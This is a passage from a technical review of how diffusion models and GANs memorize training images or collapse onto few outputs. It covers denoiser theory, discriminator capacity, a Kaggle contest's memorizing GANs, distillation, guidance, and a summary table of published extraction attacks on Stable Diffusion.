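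The delay seems to arise because neural networks learn smooth functions sooner than jagged ones. In the two-point example, the optimal denoiser has a slope of 1 in the middle at s = 1. At s = 0.2 the slope is 25, and the curve is almost a step. With 1,000 training points on a line, the optimal denoiser at low noise would be a staircase with one tread for each point. Another 1,000 points from the same source would put the treads in different places, but the overall incline would be nearly the same. A network learns the incline first, and the incline by itself makes a good denoiser. The network learns the treads later, and with more training points they are narrower and take longer to learn.

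Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same pattern for a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. Its training has two timescales, one independent of the number of training examples and the other proportional to it.

The figure of 300 steps per image will not apply to other systems. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both times, and the networks had between 1 million and 16 million parameters, which is tiny for an image generator. The experiments also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most developers use a training algorithm called Adam. On artificial data, the two timescales also appeared with Adam, but after far fewer steps.

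Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, propose estimating how small a network must be to avoid copying by comparing the training loss of two denoisers. The first is the correct denoiser for the source of the data, and the second is the memorizing formula applied to only as many training points as the network can store. They hypothesize that training produces copies when the second has the lower loss. A small network that stored a few examples perfectly would do badly on all the others, so it gets a lower loss by learning the general pattern. On artificial data drawn from mixtures of Gaussian distributions, the network size at which the two losses crossed very accurately predicted the size at which trained models switched from generating new samples to copying.

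The same work shows that with enough data, the empirical distribution becomes practically the same as its source. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 dimensions.

### Which noise levels carry the risk

Some of the noise levels a sampler passes through while generating an image contribute more to copying than others. Dodson and colleagues compared two EDM denoisers, one trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and one trained on 1,000. In ordinary sampling, the first never copied and the second copied 92.2% of the time. The researchers then swapped the denoisers over parts of the noise range, which runs from 0.002 to 80. When they swapped them between 0.14 and 8.4, the model trained on 1,000 photographs stopped copying and the one trained on 50,000 copied 92.2% of the time. Swaps above or below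 that range made almost no difference.

They argue that copying requires two conditions, which both hold only at intermediate noise. The nearest training image must have most of the weight in the optimal denoiser, and training must have covered the region where new noisy images fall.

At high noise, the first condition fails. In the first row of the two-point table, the two points and the normal distribution give the same estimate, even though the denoiser based on the two points can only produce copies. Dodson and colleagues prove more generally that, as noise increases, the optimal denoiser approaches a linear function that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. A modest sample can estimate both reasonably well.

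At low noise the second condition fails. The optimal denoiser returns the nearest training image, but a network trains only on noisy versions of the training images, which lie in thin shells around the originals. A new image with the same small amount of noise almost never falls inside one of these shells, so the training objective does not constrain the network's output for it, and the network's architecture largely determines that output. Even the denoiser that copied 92.2% of the time was far from the exact optimum at low noise. Given held-out photographs with very little noise, it almost never returned a training image, whereas the optimal denoiser nearly always did.

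A further experiment tested the explanation by skipping the middle of the noise range, levels between 1 and 5, during training. On 2,000 photographs of cars, this reduced the share of copies from 78.8% with ordinary training to 0.7%, and the FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35.

Kaiser and Kollmann located the problem in the same place by another route. They measured how much better denoisers do on training images than on held-out ones, including in EDM2 models trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The advantage was greatest at intermediate noise, and it grew with longer training and larger models. They also explain how a network's errors can prevent copying, using a denoiser that treats each training point as a blur of width δ:

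m_δ(x) = (δ²x + s²·m(x)) / (s² + δ²), with m evaluated at the higher noise level √(s² + δ²).

In the two-point example with δ = 0.5, this denoiser maps an input of 0.2 at s = 0.2 to 0.25, while the exact optimum maps it to 1.00. A full run of the sampler with this denoiser produces values scattered around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. These values are new, but equal scatter in every direction would turn a photograph into a speckled copy of itself. A real network's errors presumably yield good new images only if they run along directions in which real images vary.

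### Whether an exact fit always means copying

In many prediction tasks, a very large network can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well, because training tends to settle on a smooth function among all those that fit. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) asked why diffusion models don't get the same benefit. They argue that diffusion training also favors smooth functions, but that this leads to memorization. Standard training pairs each image with about 2,000 different draws of noise, and a smooth function that fits all of these is close to the denoiser that memorizes the training set.

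They trained networks of up to 240 million parameters on between 512 and 8,192 faces. Without regularization, the error on held-out faces first fell as the networks grew, then climbed to a peak and settled above its earlier minimum. The final error was greater at lower noise. Dodson and colleagues describe little copying at low noise, but they measured copies among finished samples rather than denoising error after very long training. The best results came from large networks whose training stopped early, so size alone did not cause the higher error.

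A model can, however, reach a training loss near zero without copying. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analyse very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training, with about as many training examples as dimensions. Such a network first learns the covariance of the data. Later it adds a narrow bump to its output around each training example, which brings the training loss almost to zero. Everywhere else it treats its input as pure noise. The sampler's path almost never meets a bump, so the outputs are neither copies nor good new samples. Copying begins only after a training time that grows faster than any power of the dimension.

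These networks are a poor model of an image generator in one important respect: before they start copying, they can only produce Gaussian distributions. The networks that Bonnaire and colleagues trained made recognizable faces and started copying after a time that grew only in proportion to the size of the training set. The very long delay is therefore probably specific to the simplified setting.

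The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that the noise goes all the way to zero. According to *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a network trained on every noise level without receiving the level as an input learns the slope of a single fixed density, made of Gaussian bumps of every width around every training point. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) studies generators that climb to the peaks of this density while the narrowest bump keeps a positive width.

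With training points at −1 and +1 and a shared width of 1 or more, the two bumps merge into one peak at 0. The exact optimum then produces the same output every time, and that output is not in the training set, so mode collapse has replaced copying. With a width of 0.5, there are two peaks, each within 0.001 of a training point, so the optimum copies the training data again.

To avoid both failures, the smoothing must merge close neighbours but keep separate groups apart. Zhou and colleagues construct training sets for which this is possible. In the simplest, the points lie on a line in pairs, one point 1/6 to either side of each whole number. With a long enough line and a suitable smoothing width, nearly every climb ends within 1/12 of a whole number, and the outputs spread almost evenly over the whole numbers. These outputs lie between 0.08 and 0.17 from the nearest training point. A fresh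 draw from the uniform distribution that the points represent would be 0.14 away on average, so the outputs are hardly copies by the held-out standard. Their variety is still limited, because they gather around half as many places as there were training points.

The proof covers only training points that lie on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Whether it extends to curved arrangements, which real images almost certainly form, is an open question. In an experiment with trained networks, the benefit was partial. The researchers trained generators on 100 photographs of cats and flagged any output whose distance to the nearest training photograph was less than two-thirds of its distance to the second nearest. The test flagged 47.1% of the images from an ordinary diffusion model and 23.6% of those from a model without the noise input.

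## What trained discriminators produced

The proof that a GAN's optimum is its own training set assumes a discriminator that can give any image any score, but real discriminators have a fixed number of parameters. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, found that this limit allows mode collapse, with or without copying.

Suppose a generator only ever produces m images, drawn at random from the reference distribution. Arora and colleagues proved that no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish this generator from the full reference distribution by more than a small margin ε, with high probability, once

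m ≥ c·p·log(p/ε)/ε²,

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out terms for the smoothness and range of the scores. The proof counts discriminators. For any one discriminator, the average score over m random images is close to its average over the whole distribution, and the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially as m grows. A network with p parameters can represent only so many meaningfully different discriminators, so a moderate m makes all their errors small at once. With a million possible discriminators, each scoring between 0 and 1, about 3,800 images bring every average within 0.05 of the truth with 99% probability. With a trillion discriminators, about 6,600 images are enough.

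Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because its size limits it. The 3,800 images could be training images, but any other random draw of 3,800 would work equally well, as would the full reference distribution. A limited discriminator therefore gives copies no particular advantage. This guarantee no longer applies if the training set has fewer images than the formula requires for a discriminator of that size, and the discriminator may then be able to pick out individual training images.

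### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a collapsed generator can win, but not that training leads to one. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested trained GANs for collapse using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two share a birthday more often than not, even though there are 366 possible dates. A random sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate, so the batch size at which duplicates become common gives an estimate of N. For each batch of generated images, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, and Arora and Zhang checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

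They began with CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. With DCGAN, a widely used design, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring 400 gives an estimate of at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set holds. Yet the researchers found no training photograph that matched the duplicates. A combination of three DCGANs, which Arora and colleagues had proposed for more stable training, did no better. A design called ALI, which also learns to map images back to the generator's inputs, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces.

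A batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, so an even chance of a duplicate means that any given pair matches with a probability of about 1 in 115,000. This collapse is mild enough that someone looking through a few dozen faces would almost never see a repeat. Arora and Zhang argued from everyday experience that real faces vary more, since most people know several thousand others and the only doppelgängers among them are twins.

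The square rule also assumes that all the images are equally likely. If one image makes up 10% of the output and the others never repeat, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time, and the rule gives an estimate of only 400 distinct images. Arora and Zhang reply that such an uneven distribution would itself be a failure.

A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 showed more severe collapse. The batch size that gave even odds of a duplicate was 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. By the square rule, a batch size of 50 implies about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 car photographs in CIFAR-10. Again, the nearest training images looked quite different from the duplicates. The results for a DCGAN trained on bedrooms were less clear. The most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 outputs. The most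 similar clean pairs didn't look alike.

Arora and Zhang also tested whether diversity depends on the discriminator's size. They trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different widths, keeping the other settings fixed. The largest discriminator had roughly 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theory, in which the number of images needed to fool a discriminator is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. But the researchers called the test crude, and a larger discriminator might increase diversity for other reasons, such as giving the generator better feedback throughout training.

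### A GAN built to memorize

A GAN can also copy its training set almost perfectly if designed to. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, that drew 924 teams and 11,192 submissions. The organizers provided 20,579 photographs of dogs and gave each submission nine hours on one graphics processor to train a model and generate 10,000 new pictures. They blocked internet access and pretrained networks to prevent shortcuts. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

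The organizers read the code of the 1,000 best submissions, and almost all of those they removed had memorized the training set on purpose. Some contestants had simply cropped or blended the training photographs. Others had built a memorizing GAN, which works as follows:

1. The discriminator trains on the training photographs alone, with no generated images, and becomes a test of membership in the training set.
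2. The contestant freezes the discriminator.
3. The generator trains to raise the frozen discriminator's score. Its input is a code for one training photograph (a list of zeros with a single 1) instead of random noise, and each code comes to produce its own photograph.
4. The contestant tunes the settings with the Inception Score or FID to avoid mode collapse.

This design achieved some of the best FIDs in the contest, and the organizers banned it after a long debate.

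All four premises of the claim about copying hold here. The discriminator learned from a finite set, it scored the training photographs highest, the optimization was strong enough to reach them, and nothing rewarded novelty. But to get this result, the contestants had to undo two basic features of a GAN, the random input and a discriminator that keeps adjusting to the generator. A frozen discriminator would score one dog image repeated 10,000 times as highly as images of 10,000 different dogs, so the input codes had to supply the variety.

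The organizers had expected memorization and ranked the submissions by a modified score, the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance, or MiFID:

MiFID = m × FID, where m = 1/(s + ε) if s < τ, and m = 1 otherwise.

The memorization distance s measures how close the generated pictures are to the training set. For each generated picture, the organizers took 1 minus the cosine similarity between its features and those of the most similar training photograph, and averaged the results. Submissions with an s below the threshold τ receive a penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose τ is 0.2. A model with an FID of 30 and an s of 0.25 keeps its score of 30, while a model with an FID of 10 and an s of 0.05 gets about 200. Lower scores are better, so the penalty puts the second model far behind the first.

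The legitimate and memorizing submissions formed two well-separated peaks in s, with slight overlap. Contestants could appeal a wrongful penalty, and the organizers read code to catch memorizers whose images differed enough from the training images to avoid a penalty. They estimated that MiFID cut review time about fivefold. The separation is less impressive than it looks, because the organizers chose the threshold and the feature network for the final ranking after roughly labelling some of the submissions. The same settings might work less well on new submissions.

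That choice of network also affected the ranking of legitimate submissions. The public leaderboard used features from Inception, and the final one used features from another network, NASNet. The top 500 legitimate submissions moved an average of about 95 places between the two FIDs, and only one was in the top five on both.

### Were the honest models copying too?

Among 500 legitimate models, the correlation between FID and memorization distance was above 0.95 on both leaderboards. Models with better FID produced pictures closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that unintentional memorization is common.

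They acknowledge that some correlation is expected, since a good picture of a dog should be closer to real photographs than a blurry blob is. But they point out that the correlation remained high among the top 100 submissions, where people could barely see any difference in quality. They argue that a fair measure of quality should be independent of closeness to the training set among those submissions.

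Without a held-out baseline, the correlation between FID and distance from the training set can't show whether a model is improving or copying. Suppose held-out dog photographs have an average distance of 0.3 from the training set. A model whose outputs go from 0.5 to 0.35 is probably just getting better at generating dogs, while one whose outputs go from 0.3 to 0.2 is starting to copy. If FID falls in both cases, the correlation looks the same.

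In later work on GAN memorization, Bai and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison for BigGAN, a large GAN, on CIFAR-10 and found that its pictures were closer to the training set than held-out photographs were. The held-out photographs came from CIFAR-10.1, which was collected later to resemble CIFAR-10, so differences between the two sets may explain part of the gap. The researchers also sorted 5,000 BigGAN pictures by distance to the nearest training photograph. Closer pictures looked better overall, but the researchers saw no difference in quality within the closest fifth. This supports the reply about the top 100, because beyond some point, getting closer to the training data no longer improves a picture.

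Another test found no sign of overfitting in GANs. Instead of starting from a generated picture and searching for similar training photographs, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, started from a real photograph y and searched for the generator input z that best reproduced it:

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − y‖².

A generator that has memorized its training set should reproduce training photographs more accurately than held-out ones. For three GANs trained on 26,000 celebrity faces, the median error was 0.7% to 2.2% lower on training photographs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

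The researchers also tested GLO, which has no discriminator. It pairs each training photograph with a fixed random input and trains the generator to reproduce the photograph from that input. AEGAN combines a discriminator with a similar reconstruction objective. The table gives the percentage by which the median error was lower on training photographs than on held-out ones.

| Training photographs | GLO | AEGAN |
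|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97% | 90% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 27% |
| 8,192 | 18% | 16% |
| 26,000 | 4% | 2% |

With 26,000 photographs, the test no longer detected overfitting in GLO or AEGAN either. Webster and colleagues could not train good pure GANs on very small sets, so their results do not show whether the GANs passed because of the discriminator or the large training set.

Latent recovery also measures whether a generator can produce an image, not how often it does. A GAN might be able to reproduce any face equally well and still generate faces near its training photographs too often. It would pass latent recovery but fail a comparison like the one for BigGAN, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

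A GAN can pass the test and still leak something recognizable from its training data. Webster and colleagues recognized the Eiffel Tower in pictures from a GAN trained on towers. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) later built an attack, described in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, that finds generated faces with the same identity as someone in the training set, even though the picture is new.

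*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports results for much smaller training sets, including a GAN trained on only 50 CIFAR-10 images. Of that GAN's outputs, 83.6% were closer to a training image than to a held-out one, which would have about a 1% chance of happening if the GAN had not memorized its training data. By this test the GAN copied, but only loosely. None of the 13 models in the comparison, which included GANs and generators without a discriminator, produced an output whose distance from a training image was within a quarter of the spacing between training images.

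*The Null Is the Hard Part* explains this by arguing that an adversarial objective, unlike a denoising one, only requires outputs to match the data in distribution, not to match any image exactly. Given the proof about a GAN's optimum, this can only be true when the discriminator is limited.

### Discriminators in fast image generators

Many developers now use discriminators to make diffusion models faster. An ordinary diffusion model may take 50 denoising steps to produce a picture. In distillation, developers use that model as a teacher to train a second model, the student, which takes about one to four steps. Some distillation methods include a discriminator that compares the student's pictures with real ones.

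Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts with the image model SDXL and with a four-step student trained using DMD2, a method that includes a discriminator. On DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, the average distance between pictures for the same prompt was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for the student. When they used SDXL for the first of the four steps and the student for the rest, the distance rose to 0.350. The student thus loses variety mainly at the start, when the model settles the overall composition. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) also traces most of the loss to the first step.

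The discriminator may not be the cause of the mode collapse, because DMD2 also uses distribution matching. This reduces KL(student‖teacher), which only weakly penalizes the student for omitting some of the teacher's outputs. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) attributes the mode collapse to distribution matching and describes the discriminator as a partial remedy. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports that adding a discriminator sometimes increases variation but makes training less stable. In *SenseFlow* (2025), a discriminator built on a pretrained vision model changed diversity only slightly.

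Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, drew many pictures per prompt to measure how much students lose. Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k pictures meets the prompt's requirements. If a single picture succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, averaged over prompts. Suppose a student always succeeds on one prompt and never on another, while its teacher succeeds 30% of the time on both. With one picture per prompt, the student leads 50% to 30%. With two, the teacher is slightly ahead at 51%, and with ten it reaches 97% while the student stays at 50%.

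Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using pass@k or, for benchmarks with graded scores, the expected best score among k pictures. Every student scored higher than its teacher with one picture per prompt, but the teacher caught up within 256 pictures in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The only student that stayed ahead on all four benchmarks had trained without a discriminator. These models also differed in architecture and training data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with one teacher, one student architecture and one set of a million images, varying only the training objective.

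| Method | Discriminator | Distribution matching | Variety for a single prompt | Best of 64 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | Yes | No | Well below the teacher throughout | Peaked early and stayed below the teacher |
| DMD2 | Yes | Yes | Fell sharply during training | Rose, then fell |
| MeanFlow | No | No | Nearly constant | Rose throughout and ended above the teacher |

The ADD result is the best evidence here that a discriminator can narrow a student's output without distribution matching. But the experiment did not include a student using distribution matching without a discriminator, so it cannot show whether the discriminator reduced or worsened DMD2's collapse.

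These comparisons measured variety, not copying from the training set. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) examines students that tend to turn a given starting noise into much the same picture as their teacher does, although distribution matching allows other pairings of noise and picture. If the teacher's picture is a copy of a training photograph, such a student may reproduce the photograph too.

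Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, tested how much copying passes from teacher to student in consistency distillation, which uses no discriminator. They trained a teacher on 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until it copied many of them, and counted copies with a network designed to recognize near-duplicates. Copies made up 21.7% of the teacher's pictures and 2.8% of the student's, and the two models had similar FIDs. More of the copying passed to the student when the training set included some photographs several times. In the classes with repeated photographs, 74.5% of the teacher's pictures and 33.5% of the student's were copies.

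## Seeking the most probable image, and guidance toward a prompt

A denoiser that fitted its training set perfectly would put all its probability on the training images, so a search for its most probable output would end at one of them. Trained denoisers learn a smoother distribution, and when researchers searched them for highly probable images, they mostly found bland pictures unlike anything in the training data. Copying is much more likely when a prompt singles out one training image.

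### Blank images, cartoons and blur

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that leans toward high density. It starts as an ordinary sampler, which adds fresh noise as it goes. At a chosen noise level it stops adding noise but otherwise takes the same steps. In the notation used for the two-point example, where m(x) is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, the rule from there on is

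dx/dσ = −2(m(x) − x)/σ.

The usual noise-free sampler follows the same rule without the factor of 2. Each time the noise level falls by 1%, this rule moves the picture 2% of the way toward the estimate, compared with 1% for the usual sampler.

Suppose the data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the switch happens at a noise level of 3. A noisy value of 3.16 is then one standard deviation from the mean. The usual sampler takes it to 1, which is still one standard deviation from the mean, so the outputs keep their proper spread. The high-density sampler takes it to 0.32, and its outputs have less than a third of the proper spread. Switching earlier, at a higher noise level, narrows its outputs further.

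With normally distributed data, this sampler finds exactly the most probable clean value for each noisy one. It has no such guarantee with images, but it still finds far more probable images than ordinary sampling does. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its outputs with 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy image, at several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood.

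The researchers then used models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet's varied photographs. When they switched at high noise, the sampler produced blank images. Switching at moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, even though none of the training sets contained cartoons. Switching at low noise produced blurry pictures.

They also took 192 real photographs from the face dataset and blurred each to six different degrees. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 pictures, including the originals, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture held, measured by compressed file size. The correlation might be weaker among unblurred photographs, because blurring widened the range of file sizes.

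The explanation is probably the same as for the 100 heads in a row. Blank walls look much alike, while gravel can lie in countless ways, so a picture of a blank wall can be far more probable than any particular picture of gravel, even if most photographs show gravel. A judge can therefore give its highest score to a blank wall even when all its scores are accurate.

So for these models, the highest-density images that the search found were bland images rather than copies of training examples. However, a training photograph could sit at a very narrow peak with even higher density, which this sampler would probably miss because its search was local and approximate.

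Likelihood is also a poor guide to which images are common. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates disagreed with human judgement and with several other measures of how dense the data are around an image. They instead measured density using an image classifier's features, and steered sampling toward sparse regions. Their tests indicated that the outputs were new, even though having so few training images in those regions could lead a model to copy them.

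Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found that a single model produced both bland images and copies. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available text-to-image model from 2022, without a prompt. They added noise to a picture, denoised it, and repeated this 10,000 times. When they added a little noise in each round, the picture usually turned into a nearly uniform colour. When they added more, it settled for long stretches on company logos and the placeholder images of web shops.

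With noise at 86% of the model's scale, one run stayed on a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search found almost the same room on shopping sites, which paste different artworks onto the same photograph. This procedure searches for pictures that the model keeps restoring, and being restored is a different property from having high density. A picture survives heavy noise only if the model returns to it from anywhere in a wide region around it, whereas a peak in the density can be narrow.

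### Score distillation

Score distillation uses a diffusion model to optimize something other than a single picture, most often a 3D object. It works as follows:

1. A program renders the object from a random camera angle.
2. It adds random noise to the picture, and the denoiser estimates that noise, given a prompt such as "a cat".
3. The program subtracts the noise it really added. What remains is what the denoiser would remove from the picture itself.
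4. The program adjusts the object so that its picture loses a little of that remainder, then starts again from another angle.

The results often have a defect known as the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces: a cat may have one face at the front and another on the back of its head. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, traced this to the objective. For each camera angle, score distillation minimizes KL(Q‖P), where Q is the rendered picture with noise added and P is the diffusion model's distribution of noisy pictures. This divergence has two parts:

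KL(Q‖P) = −(average of log P over Q) − entropy(Q).

The entropy term normally rewards variety. But an object has only one appearance from a given angle, so Q is a single picture plus Gaussian noise. Its entropy depends only on the amount of noise, and changing the object doesn't affect it. The only remaining goal is to make each view as probable as possible, separately from the others.

Suppose 60% of cat pictures show the front, 30% the side and 10% the back. An object that shows a face from every angle has an average negative log-probability of −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats. An object that shows fronts, sides and backs in the right proportions averages 0.90 nats, because its side and back views are less probable. Score distillation therefore pushes toward the cat with a face on every side.

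If the objective instead compared the pool of all views with the pool of cat pictures, the divergence would be 0.51 for the many-faced cat and zero for the properly proportioned one. Wang and colleagues added the entropy of the pooled views to the objective, which moves it toward this comparison, and the resulting objects had fewer repeated faces. Repeating the face is mode collapse among the views of one object, and by this argument it can happen whether or not the face comes from a training photograph.

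Separate runs can collapse too. *Repulsive Latent Score Distillation for Solving Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2024) shows that idealized runs of score distillation from the same starting point all converge on the same peak, because averaging the updates removes their randomness. Using different starting points can make the results more varied. The researchers also tried a force that pushes simultaneous runs apart when their pictures look alike.

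These accounts assume that score distillation climbs to peaks of the model's density. Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*. They tested score distillation on points in a plane, using the exact optimal denoiser for the training set to rule out training errors. Ordinary sampling had a precision of 0.97 (roughly, the share of outputs that fall where the data lie) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of the data that the outputs cover). Score distillation's precision was 0.08 and its recall was 0.03. It had settled on what the researchers call "phantom modes", peaks in its own objective where there are no data.

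The two-point example suggests how this can happen. With training points at −1 and +1 and a noise level of 1 or more, the density of noisy values has a single peak at 0, where there is no training point. Score distillation averages its adjustments over many noise levels, so the high levels can pull its output toward peaks like this one. Thamizharasan and colleagues suspect that the same bias makes its images blurry.

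Their own method, which does climb toward real peaks, reached a precision of 0.92 but a recall of only 0.33. The outputs covered little of the data in both cases, so the two results challenge the explanation of the collapse more than the collapse itself. They also show that a judge can score the training examples highest while a common way of optimizing against it ends up elsewhere.

### When a prompt singles out one image

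Text-to-image models usually rely on guidance, a sampling rule that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions of the noise, ε_prompt with the prompt and ε_none without it. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, give the standard combination, which with g for the guidance scale is

ε_guided = ε_none + g(ε_prompt − ε_none).

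The corresponding estimates of the clean image combine in the same way. A typical g is 7.5. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the estimate for some pixel is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. The guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1, or 1.25, which is brighter than white. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so its numbers aren't really brightnesses, but the arithmetic is the same.)

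Guidance tends to narrow the range of outputs. In experiments on points in a plane, Thamizharasan and colleagues added guidance to a trained denoiser. With ordinary sampling, precision rose only from 0.95 to 0.97, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.44.

When the prompt belongs to a single training image, the range can narrow to that image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains step by step how this happens. The paper represents a noisy picture as √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a rises from near 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end.

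**The first step.** The input is pure noise, so the picture gives no clue to what it should become. Without the prompt, the best estimate is close to the mean of all the training images. With the prompt, a network that has learned the pair well can return the training image x* immediately. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error √((1 − a)/a) times as large in the estimated image. If the average squared noise error on this pair is at most L, the estimate with the prompt therefore lies within a distance r of x* with probability at least

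1 − (1 − a)L / (a·r²),

apart from a correction that vanishes as a approaches 0. This is a demanding condition. With a at 0.01, L has to be about 1,000 times smaller than r² for the guarantee to reach 90%, so it applies only to pairs that the network has learned extremely well.

When both estimates behave as described, the guided estimate is close to

mean + g × (x* − mean).

If the average training image has a brightness of 0.5 at some pixel and the training image x* has 0.6, the first guided estimate is again 1.25. The estimate therefore exaggerates every difference between x* and the average by a factor of 7.5.

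At each intermediate step, the sampler mixes a portion η of the guided estimate into the noisy picture. Compared with a step that ignored the prompt, this shifts the picture by g × η × (the difference between the two estimates). The next prediction without the prompt starts from this shifted picture, so the prompt affects it indirectly. Kim and colleagues prove that the change in that prediction is at most the size of the shift times the network's greatest sensitivity to its input between the unshifted and shifted pictures. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the changes they calculated from the network's sensitivity closely matched those they measured. The changes tended to be larger in runs that ended nearer to the training image.

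**The last step.** The final image is the last guided estimate, and its error is

final image − x* = (estimate with prompt − x*) + (g − 1) × (estimate with prompt − estimate without).

A copy is guaranteed if both estimates are close enough to x*, but one accurate estimate isn't sufficient. If the estimate with the prompt is exactly right at 0.6 and the one without it is 0.58, the result is 0.6 + 6.5 × 0.02, or 0.73. The estimate without the prompt must also get close to x* by the end, and the shifted pictures allow it to.

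Copying starts with a prompt that singles out one image, not with guidance. When g is 1, the second term in the same equation disappears, but a model that returns x* when given the prompt still produces a copy.

Kim and colleagues also express the condition in terms of probabilities. Let π_prompt and π_none be the probabilities that the two predictions give to x* as the image behind the noisy picture. If M is the greatest length of any training image, treated as a list of numbers, the distance from the final image to x* is at most

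(M + ‖x*‖) × [g(1 − π_prompt) + (g − 1)(1 − π_none)].

With g at 7.5, π_prompt at 0.999 and π_none at 0.99, the bracket is 0.07. If π_none is only 0.5, the bracket is about 3.3, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

Kim and colleagues show that close agreement between the two predictions is not by itself a sign of copying. Suppose x* has a probability of 90% given the prompt and one in a million without it, before taking the noisy picture into account. If the picture is 22,000 times less probable under x* than under the other training images on average, both predictions give x* a probability near zero, and the two probabilities differ by 0.0004. If the picture is 485 million times more probable under x*, both probabilities are near one and differ by 0.002, so the predictions agree slightly less closely than in the first case, which involves no copying. Between these two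 cases, the difference rises to 0.999.

The experiments fit this account. Kim and colleagues took 446 captioned training images from an earlier collection of suspected copies and generated 20 pictures for each caption with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They scored each picture's similarity to the training image with SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, and counted a caption as memorized if any of its pictures scored above 0.7. By this standard, 135 captions were memorized. For those captions, the first estimate with the prompt was closer to the training image, and the guided estimate was closer to the predicted caricature. The two predictions nevertheless differed more for memorized captions than for the others through most of the process.

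The theorems assume that both predictions are the best possible given what the network receives, which no trained network achieves exactly. The experiments compare captions grouped by how their pictures turned out, so they are good evidence that copying runs have the features the theory describes, but weaker evidence that those features cause the copying.

Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added noise to images and removed it, and their results show the difference between a prompt that identifies a particular image and one that only names a subject. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, quickly led Stable Diffusion v1.4 to a particular training photograph of her. After the researchers removed the prompt, four of five runs stayed on that photograph for all 1,000 further rounds. With "Abbey Road album cover", the images were recognizable but never settled into the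 actual cover, and they drifted away within a few rounds after the prompt was removed.

### How often image models copied in early tests

An extraction attack is an attempt to make a model reproduce its training data. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) compare their attack on Stable Diffusion with three from 2022 and 2023.

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Pictures per prompt | Copied images found |
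|---|---|---|---|
| Captions chosen at random from part of the training set | 9,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Captions of the most duplicated training images | 350,000 | 500 | 109 |
| Duplicated captions for which the first denoising step removed the most noise | 30,000 | 500 | 153 |
| Product phrases from shopping sites | 108 | About 100 | 67 |

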